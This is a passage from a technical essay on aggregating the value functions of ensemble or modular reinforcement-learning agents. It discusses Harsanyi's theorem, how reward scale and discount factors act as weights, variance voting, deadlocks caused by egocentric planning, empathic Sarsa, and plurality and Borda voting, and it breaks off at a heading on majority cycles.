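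Greaves answers that "well-being" had no precise scale before decision theory, so utility had no such scale to differ from. On this view, Harsanyi made a vague term precise, and the dispute is mostly about words. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) concedes that he and Sen ignored a relevant feature of expected utility theory, but he still finds the defence based on that feature inadequate as a normative argument.

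The square-root case matters in practice because an ensemble that satisfies the premises can favour equal splits of a resource only if its members gain less utility from each additional unit. Such members are also averse to risk, and would prefer a certain 5 units to an even chance of 10 or 0. Within Harsanyi's framework, a designer therefore cannot make the ensemble averse to inequality while keeping its members neutral towards risk.

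### Where the weights come from

The theorem shows that weights exist but does not determine their values. In the proof, w₁ is the value the group assigns to the outcome that is best for member 1 and worst for member 2, and it can be any positive number. Since units of utility are arbitrary, replacing each uᵢ with wᵢuᵢ turns the weighted sum into an unweighted one. For this reason, Greaves accepts that Harsanyi established weighted utilitarianism at most.

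Justifying equal weights requires a further premise. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use a principle of impartiality, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. This principle can be applied only if members' levels of well-being are already comparable.

Harsanyi's second argument also relies on comparisons between members. It imagines an observer who has an equal chance of becoming any member of the group and would take on that member's preferences. If the observer satisfies the axioms, the value of an option is the plain average of the members' utilities. But the observer's own preferences have to include a judgment about whether being member 1 under L is better than being member 3 under R. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, add that if the observer's chances of becoming each member are subjective,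 different observers will arrive at different weights.

The original theorem also concerns one fixed set of utility functions, so it does not determine whether or how the weights should change when a member's utilities change. Mongin (1994) proved an analogue for rules defined over many possible sets of utilities, and argued that this result answers at least one of Sen's major objections. The question matters for ensembles because some normalization methods recompute the weights from the members' own values.

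### The unit of reward as a hidden weight

When an engineer averages Q-values without choosing weights, the units of the rewards choose them. Rescaling a member's rewards rescales its Q-values but leaves its own best policy unchanged, and in the three-member example that is enough to make any of the actions win:

| Member 3's values multiplied by | Total for L | Total for M | Total for R | Choice |
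|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10 | 9 | 1.5 | L |
| 1 | 10 | 12 | 6 | M |
| 4 | 10 | 24 | 24 | M or R |
| 5 | 10 | 28 | 30 | R |

Any factor above 4 moves the choice from M to R, and any factor below 0.5 moves it to L. Member 3 would choose R on its own in every row. Watching a member act alone therefore doesn't show how much it will influence the average.

Discounting changes the scale of Q-values too. A constant reward of 1 per step is worth 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99, so a member trained with the higher γ may dominate the average even if all members' rewards are on the same scale.

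In modular reinforcement learning, which builds one agent from members that each learn part of a task, rescaling one member's rewards can worsen the agent's performance. In *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, Simpkins and Isbell (2019) trained a simulated rabbit on a 5 × 5 grid. One member learned to find food, with a reward of 1 for eating and −0.1 for every other step. Another learned to avoid a wolf, with −1 for being caught and 0.1 for every step survived. The agent took the action with the highest sum of Q-values. When they multiplied the wolf member's rewards by 10, the agent settled at a clearly lower score.

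Gupta, Anand and colleagues (2021), in *Action Selection For Composable Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found the same weakness in a similar rabbit world, a racetrack and the Atari game Qbert, training each method with five random seeds. In their rabbit world the mismatch was reversed. The food member's rewards were much larger, so the agent ignored the predator and soon died. They chose reward settings on which summing was known to do badly, so these results show that mismatched scales can make summing fail, but not how often they do. A further test in the rabbit world is more informative because it used five reward scales. Summing was unstable and scored lower on many of them.

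Both teams fixed the problem by adding an arbitrator, another learner with its own reward for the whole task. Simpkins and Isbell's arbitrator, Arbi-Q, picks one member to control each step. Its performance held up when the wolf rewards were multiplied by ten, though Simpkins and Isbell scored every method on the same reward that Arbi-Q was trained to maximize. Gupta and colleagues trained an arbitrator that gives each member a weight between 0 and 1 in every state. It did well under all the reward scales they tried, while Arbi-Q learned slowly and settled on worse policies, because giving one member full control rules out compromise.

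These arbitrators work because the rabbit has an overall goal against which to measure the value of food and safety. Gupta and colleagues defined "comparable" rewards as those with which summing did about as well as a single agent trained on the whole task. On Qbert, summing still failed to produce a good policy with the rewards they had selected as comparable, and they suspect that the right weights vary from state to state. This result is not evidence against Harsanyi's theorem, because the score in Qbert need not be a weighted sum of the members' returns, and the summing method also let each member assume that it would control later actions, which is a separate source of error. Members that represent people with different goals have no overall score to learn from, so their ensemble needs another way to set the scale.

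### Normalizing the members' values

The obvious remedy is to rescale each member's Q-values by a measure of their spread. Alamdari and colleagues describe the simplest version, which sets each individual's worst achievable return to 0 and the best to 1. In the three-member example, the totals become 2 for L, 2.27 for M and 1 for R, so M wins whatever units the members started with.

Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, divide by the standard deviation instead. Their members are ethical theories, and each theory i has a credence Cᵢ, the probability that it is the correct one. They want every theory to have influence in proportion to its credence, whatever units it uses. Their method, variance voting, first measures how much a member's Q-values differ between the k available actions, averaged over the states that the ensemble visits:

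σᵢ² = E_s[ (1/k) Σ_a ( Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s) )² ]

Here μᵢ(s) is member i's average Q-value over the actions in state s. The ensemble then takes the action with the highest score:

score(s, a) = Σᵢ Cᵢ ( Qᵢ(s, a) − μᵢ(s) ) / √(σᵢ² + ε)

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero when a member is indifferent between all actions. In the example, member 1 has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2.16, and member 3 has a mean of 3.33 and a standard deviation of 2.49. Giving every member the same weight of 1 yields these scores:

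| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 0.93 | 0.46 | −1.39 |
| Member 2 | 0.93 | 0.46 | −1.39 |
| Member 3 | −1.34 | 0.27 | 1.07 |
| Total | 0.52 | 1.19 | −1.71 |

M wins again, and multiplying member 3's values by 5 or 500 no longer changes the result. Ecoffet and Lehman confirmed this in a small simulated trolley problem, where an agent can divert a runaway trolley from several people towards one. Utilitarianism counted everyone harmed, while deontology counted only the harm that the agent caused. Making deontology's penalty ten times larger changed the choices made by a plain weighted sum but not those made by variance voting.

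Because σᵢ is an average over states, a member still has more influence in states where its Q-values differ more between actions. The agent became readier to divert the trolley as X, the number of people on the main track, grew. Normalizing separately in every state would remove this effect. With only two actions, each member's scores would always be +1 and −1, however large or small the gap between its Q-values.

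The "doomsday" experiment exposed the price of normalization. Ecoffet and Lehman added a third action that harms a huge number of people:

| | Divert the trolley | Do nothing | Doomsday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −X | −300 |
| Deontology | −1 | 0 | −10 |

Both theories rank doomsday last, and the agent never chose it, but making it available switched the agent from diverting the trolley to doing nothing across a wide range of credences and values of X. The −300 raises utilitarianism's standard deviation far more than the −10 raises deontology's, so utilitarianism has less influence on the choice among the other actions. Ecoffet and Lehman trained each variant only once, but the effect follows from the formula. If the problem is reduced to a single decision, with X drawn evenly between 1 and 10 as in their training, the ensemble diverts the trolley at X = 10 when its credence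 in utilitarianism is above 37% without the doomsday action, or above 78% with it.

The three-member example can go wrong in the same way. Adding an action D, worth −30 to members 1 and 2 and −1 to member 3, makes the ensemble switch from M to R under variance voting, even though D is every member's worst option. Rescaling each member's values to the range 0 to 1 produces the same switch. The plain sum still picks M, because the totals for L, M and R don't depend on D.

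Deleting actions that are worse for everyone would fix both cases, but Ecoffet and Lehman see no obvious way to extend this to more complex ones. Simpkins and Isbell report a general obstacle, a 2006 result by Bhat, Isbell and Mateas based on Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem. With three or more actions, no rule for combining arbitrary members can respect unanimity, ignore irrelevant actions, be unaffected by rescaling and avoid a dictator all at once. The plain sum is sensitive to scale, and variance voting is sensitive to irrelevant actions.

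Ecoffet and Lehman note that once the σᵢ have settled, variance voting is a weighted sum and so inherits the members' rationality. This holds within one environment, but a new action, or a change in which states the ensemble visits, changes the weights, and then no fixed utility function explains the choices both before and after. The σᵢ and the ensemble's policy also depend on each other. Training settled in all of Ecoffet and Lehman's variance-voting experiments, but they also construct an environment in which it can't.

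An engineer could avoid most of this by normalizing once, over a broad and fixed set of situations, and keeping the weights. The ensemble would then be coherent, but someone would still have to choose the situations, and that choice would determine how much each member's goals count relative to the others'.

### Members with different beliefs

All of this assumes that the members agree on probabilities. If they don't, fixed weights can violate the Pareto premise.

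Suppose the ensemble will make an observation before it chooses between L, M and R. Members 1 and 2 assign probability 0.1 to a positive observation, and member 3 assigns 0.9. With equal fixed weights, the ensemble plays M whatever the observation, which is worth 4 to each member. Another plan is to play R after a positive observation and L after a negative one. Its expected value is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 for members 1 and 2 and 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 for member 3, so it is worth more than M to every member.

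Andrew Critch's *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) derives a rule for members with different beliefs. A Pareto-optimal policy must evaluate each member's utility using that member's own beliefs, and over time it must give more priority to the members whose beliefs better predict what the machine observes.

The reason is visible in the quantity such a policy maximizes. Before anything happens, it is a weighted sum of the members' expected utilities, each calculated with the member's own probabilities Pᵢ. Written out over histories h, this is

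Σ_h [ w₁P₁(h)u₁(h) + w₂P₂(h)u₂(h) + … ]

As a history unfolds, member i's remaining utility is effectively weighted by wᵢ times the probability that member i gave to what has happened so far. In the example, a positive observation changes the weights from (1, 1, 1) to (0.1, 0.1, 0.9). Member 3 then counts nine times as much as either of the others, which exceeds the factor of 4 at which R overtakes M. A negative observation changes the weights to (0.9, 0.9, 0.1), and L wins. This works like a bet in which each member gains influence over those that disagreed if the observation it gave the higher probability occurs.

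If all the members share one utility function, the shift is ordinary learning. The wᵢ act as prior probabilities that each member's model is correct, and the formula updates them by Bayes' rule. The ensemble remains a coherent expected-utility maximizer whose beliefs are a linear pool of the members' beliefs.

When members' goals differ, the better forecasters gain more influence, regardless of the merits of their goals. MIRI's summary acknowledges that this gives good predictors a large advantage and suggests that parties might trade information for control, but it does not specify how.

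An ensemble with one set of probabilities and fixed weights can't always satisfy Pareto either. Consider bets that affect only member 1. The other members are indifferent, so Pareto requires the group to rank these bets as member 1 does, using member 1's probabilities. Likewise, bets that affect only member 3 require member 3's probabilities. If the two members' probabilities differ, the group can't use both. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser (1979) and Philippe Mongin (1995) proved more general impossibility results of this kind. Mongin and Pivato conclude that Harsanyi's theorems do not extend well to people with different subjective probabilities, and regard this as a challenge to any use of the theorems.

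They distinguish three options. The group can respect its members' preferences as they stand before the uncertainty is resolved, as Critch does, respect only their preferences over final outcomes and use its own probabilities, or compromise between the two. The choice matters because the plan above resembles the heads-or-tails bet that two members with opposite beliefs both accept. Whatever the true probability of a positive observation, the plan's expected total is at most 10, while M always yields 12. Greaves reports that Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont argue that individuals are sovereign over their tastes but not over their factual beliefs.

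That argument seems right for members whose beliefs differ because they trained on different samples of one environment. An engineer can pool their data or predictions first, then add their utilities with fixed weights. Critch's rule suits the case MIRI has in mind, where separate groups of developers must each agree to build a shared system. A group that expects to do better under its own beliefs has a reason to agree, and no outsider has the authority to replace those beliefs.

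### Members with different discount factors

Different discount factors also make the members' relative weights change with delay, even when the members agree about every probability. In the weighted sum of returns, member i's reward t steps away has weight wᵢγᵢᵗ. If members 1 and 2 have γ = 0.5 and member 3 has γ = 0.9, member 3's weight relative to each of the others grows by a factor of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 with every step of delay.

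Suppose that the choice between L, M and R comes up once, t steps from now, and pays its values immediately. From today's point of view the totals are:

| Steps until the choice | L | M | R | Preferred plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.25 | 3.92 | 4.37 | R |
| 2 | 2.50 | 5.24 | 4.86 | M |
| 1 | 5.00 | 7.60 | 5.40 | M |
| 0 | 10.00 | 12.00 | 6.00 | M |

Three steps ahead, member 3's relative weight is 1.8³ = 5.8, above the threshold of 4, so the ensemble plans to play R. One step later the weight is only 3.2, and the ensemble switches to M, although nothing has changed except the time. Any reward it had given up to prepare for R would be wasted.

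Pitis's work-and-play agent fails for the same reason. The weighted reward today is 0.5 for play and 0.3 for work, but tomorrow it is 0.25 for play and 0.27 for work, so on any given day work looks better only from the next day on. By his theorem, no single Markov reward reproduces the sum.

The ensemble could keep to its plans by always discounting from the first step, so that a reward at step t keeps the weight it had at the start. Its reward would then depend on the time as well as on the state and action. The most patient member, member 3, would also come to dominate, counting 357 times as much as either of the others after ten steps. Variance voting won't reliably remove the problem, because it rescales each member's values as a whole and leaves the relative weights of early and late rewards within them unchanged. Ecoffet and Lehman's definitions allow each ethical theory its own discount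 factor, but their experiments use short episodes and set every factor to 1, so the conflict never arises there.

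## Which future behaviour the averaged Q-values assume

So far, L, M and R have produced their rewards as soon as the ensemble chose them. When rewards come later, a member's Q-value also depends on who chooses the actions in between. Q-learning estimates that value as if the member will choose all those actions, but in an ensemble no member has that control. The sum can then combine Q-values based on futures that cannot all happen, even if the members share a discount factor, agree on every probability and have well-chosen weights.

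### Adding up incompatible futures

*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) gives a small example. Two members each want a different goal, and reaching either one ends the episode. Let each goal be worth 1 to the member that wants it and 0 to the other, with γ = 0.9. The ensemble can go to goal 1, go to goal 2 or wait. Going to either goal scores 1 + 0 = 1. Waiting scores 0.9 for each member, because each Q-value assumes that the member will head for its own goal on the next step. The total for waiting is 1.8, so the ensemble waits. The totals are the same on every later step, so it never reaches either goal. Tossing a coin between the goals would give each member an expected 0.5 instead of 0, so the ensemble fails the Pareto test.

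Laroche and colleagues compare this with Buridan's ass, the donkey that dies because it is equally hungry and thirsty and can't choose between food and water. The ensemble differs from the donkey because waiting scores higher than either goal, so breaking ties at random would change nothing. This can happen even when the goals aren't equally valuable. If they are worth 1 and 0.8, waiting scores 1.62 and the better goal scores 1.

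The inequality behind this holds for any members and any positive weights. Let s′ be the next state, wⱼ the weight of member j, and a* the action with the highest weighted sum of Q-values in s′. No member values a* above its own favourite action, so max_a Qⱼ(s′, a) ≥ Qⱼ(s′, a*) for every j. Multiplying by the weights and adding gives

Σⱼ wⱼ max_a Qⱼ(s′, a) ≥ Σⱼ wⱼ Qⱼ(s′, a*) = max_a Σⱼ wⱼ Qⱼ(s′, a)

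The right-hand side is the best total that one shared action can achieve. Summed Q-learning values use the left-hand side, which assumes every member takes its own best action at once. The two sides are equal only if some action is best for all members. The sum therefore overrates actions that lead to states where the members disagree. Multiplying the members' Boltzmann policies makes the same error, because it adds their Q-values in the exponent.

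The three-member example has a large gap of this kind. The members' maxima add up to 5 + 5 + 6 = 16, but the highest sum is 12, for M. Suppose that L, M and R each end the episode, and add an action W that waits for one step, again with γ = 0.9:

| | L | M | R | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Member 2 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Member 3 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 5.4 |
| Sum | 10 | 12 | 6 | 14.4 |

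The ensemble now waits forever, and every member gets 0 instead of the 4 it would have had from M. The same happens for any γ above 12/16 = 0.75. Checking the members' estimates wouldn't reveal the problem, since all three rate W above M.

### Attractors

Laroche and colleagues call a state x an attractor if

max_a Σⱼ wⱼ Qⱼ(x, a) < γ Σⱼ wⱼ max_a Qⱼ(x, a)

where a on the left runs over the actions other than standing still. The right-hand side is what standing still for one step would score, so the ensemble would stay in an attractor if it could. Both examples above satisfy the definition, with 1 < 1.8 and 12 < 14.4.

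An ensemble can also get stuck while moving. In an earlier version of the paper, Laroche and colleagues place an agent in a 2 × 2 square with eight pieces of fruit around it. From each cell, two moves lead straight to fruit and two lead to another cell of the square. When γ is above 0.5, the moves within the square score higher. By symmetry, the agent faces the same choice in the next cell, so it keeps moving around the square without eating anything.

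Attractors can't exist if all members are "progressive", which means that no action is ever worse for a member than losing a turn:

Qⱼ(x, a) ≥ γ max_b Qⱼ(x, b) for every state x and action a

Summing this over the members contradicts the definition of an attractor. Scheduling can meet the condition if each member is responsible for one job and work on other jobs only delays that job. Navigation doesn't meet it, because a step away from a goal is worse than standing still. The two-goal case also fails, because going to goal 2 ends the episode and member 1 gets no reward.

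A low discount factor also rules out attractors. Laroche and colleagues prove that γ ≤ 1/(|A| − 1) is enough, where |A| is the number of actions, provided that the environment is deterministic, no reward is negative and every action can be reversed by another. Suppose the members are grouped by the action they prefer, with V the total value of the most valuable group and U the total for everyone else. Standing still scores γ(V + U). The leading group's action scores at least V + γ²U, because it delays the other members by at most two steps, one going and one coming back. The difference is (1 − γ)(V − γU). There are at most |A| − 1 other groups, each worth no more than V, so the difference can't be negative under this bound.

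With four directions of movement, the bound is 1/3. That is a severe restriction, since at γ = 1/3 a reward of 1 ten steps away adds less than 0.00002 to the return, compared with 0.35 at γ = 0.9.

An agent stops moving only if some action lets it stay put, such as walking into a wall. Laroche and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has a wall to the south and three pieces of fruit, each two steps away in a different direction. Walking into the wall scores 3γ², because all three pieces stay two steps away. Moving towards one piece scores γ + 2γ³, because it brings that piece closer and takes the agent further from the other two. Walking into the wall scores higher whenever γ is between 0.5 and 1. At γ = 0.9 it scores 2.43 and moving scores 2.36, while at γ = 0.4 the scores are 0.48 and 0.53.

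### Evaluating what the ensemble will do

The obvious repair is to change the assumption about later actions. Laroche and colleagues distinguish three kinds of planning. Egocentric planning, which is what Q-learning does, assumes that each member will control the later actions itself. Agnostic planning assumes that every later action is chosen uniformly at random. Empathic planning assumes that the ensemble will take the action with the highest summed Q-value.

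In the two-goal case, suppose the ensemble settles the tie between the goals in favour of goal 1. Waiting then has these values:

| Planning | Member 1 | Member 2 | Total for waiting | Total for goal 1 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egocentric | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.80 | 1 | Wait |
| Agnostic | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 1 | Goal 1 |
| Empathic | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 | 1 | Goal 1 |

Under empathic planning, member 2's value for waiting is 0 because the ensemble is going to goal 1.

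The idea is older than the name. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, proposed an agent whose members each learn from their own reward and report a Q-value for every action to an arbitrator, which takes the action with the highest sum. They found that the agent's policy is optimal overall if the members learn by Sarsa, but not if they learn by Q-learning. Sarsa replaces the highest Q-value in the next state with the Q-value of the action that the agent takes there:

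new Qⱼ(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Qⱼ(s, a) + α × ( rⱼ + γ Qⱼ(s′, a′) )

Here rⱼ is member j's reward and a′ is the ensemble's next action.

The proof that this works is short. Let f(s′) be the action with the highest weighted sum QΣ = Σⱼ wⱼQⱼ in s′. If every member evaluates the ensemble's greedy policy, then

Qⱼ(s, a) = E[ Rⱼ + γ Qⱼ(s′, f(s′)) ]

Multiply by wⱼ, add over the members, and write R for the weighted sum of their rewards:

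QΣ(s, a) = E[ R + γ QΣ(s′, f(s′)) ] = E[ R + γ max_a′ QΣ(s′, a′) ]

The last step uses the definition of f and gives the Bellman optimality equation for the reward R, whose only solution is the optimal Q-function for R. The ensemble is therefore a coherent expected-utility maximizer. It passes the lottery test because it ranks policies by a weighted sum of the members' expected returns, the planning test because one reward and one discount factor explain its behaviour in every state, and the Pareto test because the weights are positive.

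This shows that the ensemble is optimal if training converges, but not that training will converge. The earlier version of the paper by Laroche and colleagues shows that it does when the members use Sarsa updates with f(s′) as the next action. The weighted sum of their updates is then exactly the Q-learning update for R, so the ensemble learns just as a single Q-learner would and converges under the same conditions.

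Ordinary Sarsa needs one more condition because it learns from the actions the agent actually takes, including random exploratory ones. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that Sarsa reaches the optimal values only if exploration fades out while the agent still tries every action in every state infinitely often. With constant exploration, an agent near a cliff learns to take a longer route away from the edge, because a random action could take it over.

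Sarsa does not help either if each member learns alone. *Global Policy Construction in Modular Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Song and Ballard, 2015) used a version of Sarsa to train separate members for prizes, obstacles and a predator, then stored their Q-values and combined them later. Those values reflect what each member would do by itself. Other implementations make the members evaluate the joint policy, as the proof requires. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) uses a separate network for each part of a robot's reward but updates all of them with the same next action, the one with the highest summed Q-value. *Sequence Compression Speeds Up Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise computes the policy from the overall Q-value.

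The proof also requires every member to see the full state. A member that sees only the agent's position and one piece of fruit can't tell whether the ensemble will go for that fruit or run from a ghost. It has to predict the next action from its partial view, and different members' predictions may conflict. Laroche and colleagues then have no guarantee of convergence, although they never saw training fail to converge. Egocentric and agnostic planning do converge with partial views, provided that each member's view is enough to predict its own next view, because neither depends on the other members' Q-values.

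Empathic members are also harder to reuse. *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) points out that an engineer can change the weights afterwards and still get correct values for the existing policy, without retraining. Because these values describe the old policy, acting greedily on their reweighted sum may fall short of the best policy under the new weights, though it does at least as well as the old one. The same limit applies to *Strategy Masking* (2025), which adjusts an agent after training by changing the weight on each part of its reward, and can make a weight negative to discourage a behaviour.

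### The Pac-Boy experiment

Laroche and colleagues compared the three kinds of planning in Pac-Boy, a simplified version of the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man. The player can occupy 76 positions in an 11-by-11 maze. The player starts at one of them, and each of the other 75 has a 50% chance of holding fruit. Two ghosts move at random. Eating a piece of fruit earns 1 point and touching a ghost loses 10. The game ends when the fruit is gone or after 300 steps. A perfect player would average 37.5 points, and a random one scores about −80.

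The ensemble had one member for each piece of fruit and one for each ghost, about 40 in total at the start of a game. The fruit members saw only Pac-Boy's position, and the ghost members saw Pac-Boy and their own ghost. This reduced a problem with about 10²⁸ states to tables with at most 5,776 states each, but it also made the optimality proof for empathic planning inapplicable.

| Planning | γ | Result after training |
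|---|---|---|
| Egocentric | 0.4 | Near-optimal, and about 20 turns faster than empathic |
| Egocentric | 0.9 | Barely better than the weakest baseline |
| Agnostic | 0.9 | Better than that, but rarely ate all the fruit |
| Empathic | 0.9 | Near-optimal |

With egocentric planning at γ = 0.9, Pac-Boy went straight to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close, which it then avoided perfectly. The theory predicts this behaviour in a place with fruit on all sides. At γ = 0.4, Pac-Boy no longer got stuck. Attractors can still exist at this value because it is above 1/3, but it is below 0.5, the threshold at which walking into a wall becomes attractive. Pac-Boy mostly went for the nearest fruit, which works well in this maze.

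Agnostic planning had the opposite weakness. A random walk near a ghost often ends in a collision, so the ghost members' values kept Pac-Boy away from fruit that a careful player could have reached safely. Egocentric planning works best near ghosts, because the large penalty lets the ghost member control the next few moves, roughly as its values assume. Ghost members also don't create the deadlock, since they only push the agent away. Laroche and colleagues report very good results at high γ from a hybrid that used egocentric planning for the ghosts and empathic planning for the fruit.

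When random noise was added to every member's reward, empathic planning at γ = 0.9 did better than egocentric planning at γ = 0.4, even when empathic planning's noise had 100 times the variance. At γ = 0.4, a reward of 1 five steps away is worth only 0.01, which is easily lost in noise, while at γ = 0.9 it is worth 0.59. The comparison shows a drawback of lowering γ to avoid attractors, but it changes the discount factor and the planning method together, so it doesn't show that empathic planning is itself more resistant to noise.

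### When the wrong values are easier to learn

Egocentric values are still used partly because they are simple. Laroche and colleagues tested this on a 5 × 5 grid with five pieces of fruit. They trained the same small neural network on the exact values of 1,000 states under different definitions of value, including the length of the shortest route through all the fruit and the optimal discounted return. Both of these require finding the best of up to 120 orders for visiting the fruit. The egocentric value is the sum of γ^distance over the pieces of fruit.

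The first two definitions led to much better behaviour when the values were perfect, but the ranking reversed when a network trained on 1,000 states estimated them. Egocentric values were the easiest to learn, especially when the network predicted a value for each piece of fruit separately. Their advantage shrank sharply as the discount factor γ approached 1, because of attractors. Approximating the wrong target can therefore work better than approximating the right one, at least when data are scarce and γ is moderate.

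van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, make a similar case for agnostic values. They acknowledge that acting on the sum of the members' greedy values is generally not optimal, and show that values for a random policy do add up correctly. In a 10 × 10 fruit task, their decomposed agent clearly beat a standard deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network trained by Q-learning, although both had the same network structure. The decomposed agent did best with the random-policy values.

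On Ms. Pac-Man, their agent averaged 25,304 points from the standard start and 23,770 from random starting points. The human scores were 15,693 and 15,375, and the best earlier learning methods had reached 6,673 and 2,251. The agent learned nearly 1,800 separate value functions with about a thousand states each. Decomposition was not the only contributor to these scores, since van Seijen and his colleagues also added a large penalty for touching ghosts, special exploration bonuses and a rescaling of the point-scoring values, without which the ghosts dominated the sum. A conventional agent given similar inputs scored only 2,423, so separating the objects on the screen was not the main reason for the gain.

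Conflicting goals among members can also help exploration. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, built an agent that moved around a grid to keep four internal levels, like those of food and water, close to a target. One version was a single DQN. The other summed the Q-values of four egocentric members, one per level, with the same total number of parameters. The single network needed a long period of random exploration to do well, while the ensemble did as well or better with almost none. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that when one member's preference determines the action, the others experience parts of the grid they would not have chosen to visit.

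The ensemble also coped better when the experimenters fixed one level at 20, far above its target of 5. Part of this advantage may come from the single network's reward formula, which depended on the square root of the summed fourth powers of the deviations, so one huge deviation left the others with little effect on the reward. Bringing another level from 2 units off target to 1 would then earn the single network about 0.03, compared with 3 for the ensemble member responsible for that level. Both agents used γ = 0.5, the best setting for the single network, so the experiment provides little evidence about egocentric planning over long horizons. The follow-up paper, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt in complex changing worlds*, reports benefits from the modular design in a wider range of environments.

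### One policy with several value estimates

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 remove the egocentric error by keeping separate value estimates but computing them all for one shared policy. *Locally-Guided Actor-Critic* (2026) does this for an agent that must reach a sequence of goals. Its value function takes two goals as inputs, the one whose reward it predicts and the one the policy is currently pursuing. The total value is then exactly the sum of the values for each goal, if the goals' rewards add up and the agent can reach each goal independently of the others.

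Even with a shared policy, learning several values at once is still a problem. *Value-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning Framework for Taxiway Routing with Hierarchical Conflict-Aware Observations* (2026) splits the reward for guiding aircraft on the ground into five parts, including arrival, distance and head-on conflicts. It gives more weight in training to the parts that are rare or hard to predict, without changing the summed reward.

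Optimizing each part separately can still change the result. *Rethinking Reinforcement Fine-Tuning in LVLM* (2026), on training models that handle images and text, gives an upper bound on the loss from scoring each reward separately and adding the scores. The bound is small when the rewards are nearly uncorrelated, as with rewards for correct formatting and accurate answers. Conflicting rewards are negatively correlated, so they don't meet that condition.

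*Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) resolves conflicts between rewards by ranking them. Each reward gives a direction in which to adjust the policy. When two directions conflict, the method removes the part of the lower-priority direction that opposes the higher-priority one, then adds the two. If the higher-priority direction is (1, 0) and the lower-priority one is (−1, 1), plain addition gives (0, 1), while this method gives (1, 1). Training therefore no longer follows the summed reward, so the proof for empathic planning doesn't apply to the resulting policy, even though every value estimate refers to the same future behaviour.

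## Majority and rank voting over actions

An ensemble can avoid much of the trouble with averaging if it ignores the size of the members' Q-values and uses only the order in which each member ranks the actions. Under plurality, it plays the action a that maximizes

Σᵢ 1[ a = argmax_b Qᵢ(s, b) ]

where argmax_b picks out member i's highest-valued action, and 1[…] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Under Borda, it maximizes

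Σᵢ #{ b : Qᵢ(s, b) < Qᵢ(s, a) }

where # counts the actions that member i values less than a. In the three-member example, the two rules agree with each other but not with the sum:

| | L | M | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality votes | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Borda points | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Sum of Q-values | 10 | 12 | 6 |

The Borda count gives M some credit because no member ranks it last. But each place in a ranking counts for one point, however large the difference in value. Members 1 and 2 each rank L one place above M and value it 1 unit more, while member 3 ranks M one place above L and values it 4 units more. L therefore finishes one point ahead of M.

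### What ignoring intensity buys

Votes do not depend on reward scale. Multiplying member 3's values by 5 made R win under averaging. Under voting, L still wins, because member 3's ballot stays the same whether its values are multiplied by 5 or 500 or all increased by 1,000.

Voting is useful even when the members share a goal. In *Off-Policy Reward Shaping with Ensembles*, Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues (2015) trained members on one task with different shaping rewards. These were extra rewards of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ(s) is an engineer's guess at how promising state s is. Rewards of this form don't change which policies are optimal, but they do change the size of the Q-values, and engineers rarely know in advance how large the shaping rewards should be. Harutyunyan and colleagues trained members with many reward scales at once and let them vote, which they say "mitigates the magnitude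 bias". An ensemble with a wide range of scales did at least as well as one with tuned scales.

Plurality also avoids the waiting problem that egocentric Q-values cause under averaging. A member that expects to control the next step values waiting at γ times the value of its best action, so waiting is never its first choice if that value is positive. With the waiting action W added to the example, L still wins by two votes to one. Borda offers less protection, because all three members rank W second and it ties with L on 6 points.

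The price is that the ensemble would still play L if L were worth −1,000 to member 3 instead of 0.

### How the list of actions changes the result

Suppose an engineer splits L into two equivalent actions, L₁ and L₂. Their true values are equal, but trained estimates will differ slightly, so member 1 may rank L₁ first and member 2 may rank L₂ first. L₁, L₂ and R then tie with one vote each. With four members like member 1 and three like member 3, L wins 4–3 before the split. Afterwards, L₁ and L₂ may get two votes each, so R wins with three, although R has the lowest sum of the original three actions. Harutyunyan and colleagues give a vote to every action that shares a member's top value. This prevents the votes from being divided when Q-values tie exactly, but not when they differ by 0.001.

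Borda tends to reward duplicates. If every member ranks L₁ just above L₂, L₁ gets 7 points, L₂ and M get 4 each, and R gets 3. Duplicating M can change the winner. If the original list instead gains two actions, M′ and M″, that every member ranks just below M, a first choice is worth 4 points, so L gets 4 + 4 + 0 = 8 and M gets 3 + 3 + 3 = 9. The ensemble switches from L to M, though no member changed its ranking of L, M and R, and nobody would choose M′ or M″. Borda uses the number of actions between L and M on a ballot as a crude measure of how strongly a member prefers one to the other, and that number depends on which actions the designer listed.

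An engineer chooses the candidate actions for a reinforcement-learning agent, whereas the candidates in a political election mostly exist before the vote. For example, the engineer might divide a steering range into five settings or fifty, usually for computational reasons. If one part of the range is divided more finely than the rest, Borda can favour that part, while plurality can split its support.

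Borda violates independence of irrelevant alternatives here. This condition from social choice theory requires the group's ranking of two options to depend only on how the members rank those two. The same problem occurs in reward models. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that the standard method of fitting them to human judgements can rank two responses differently depending on which other comparisons are in the dataset.

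### Majority cycles

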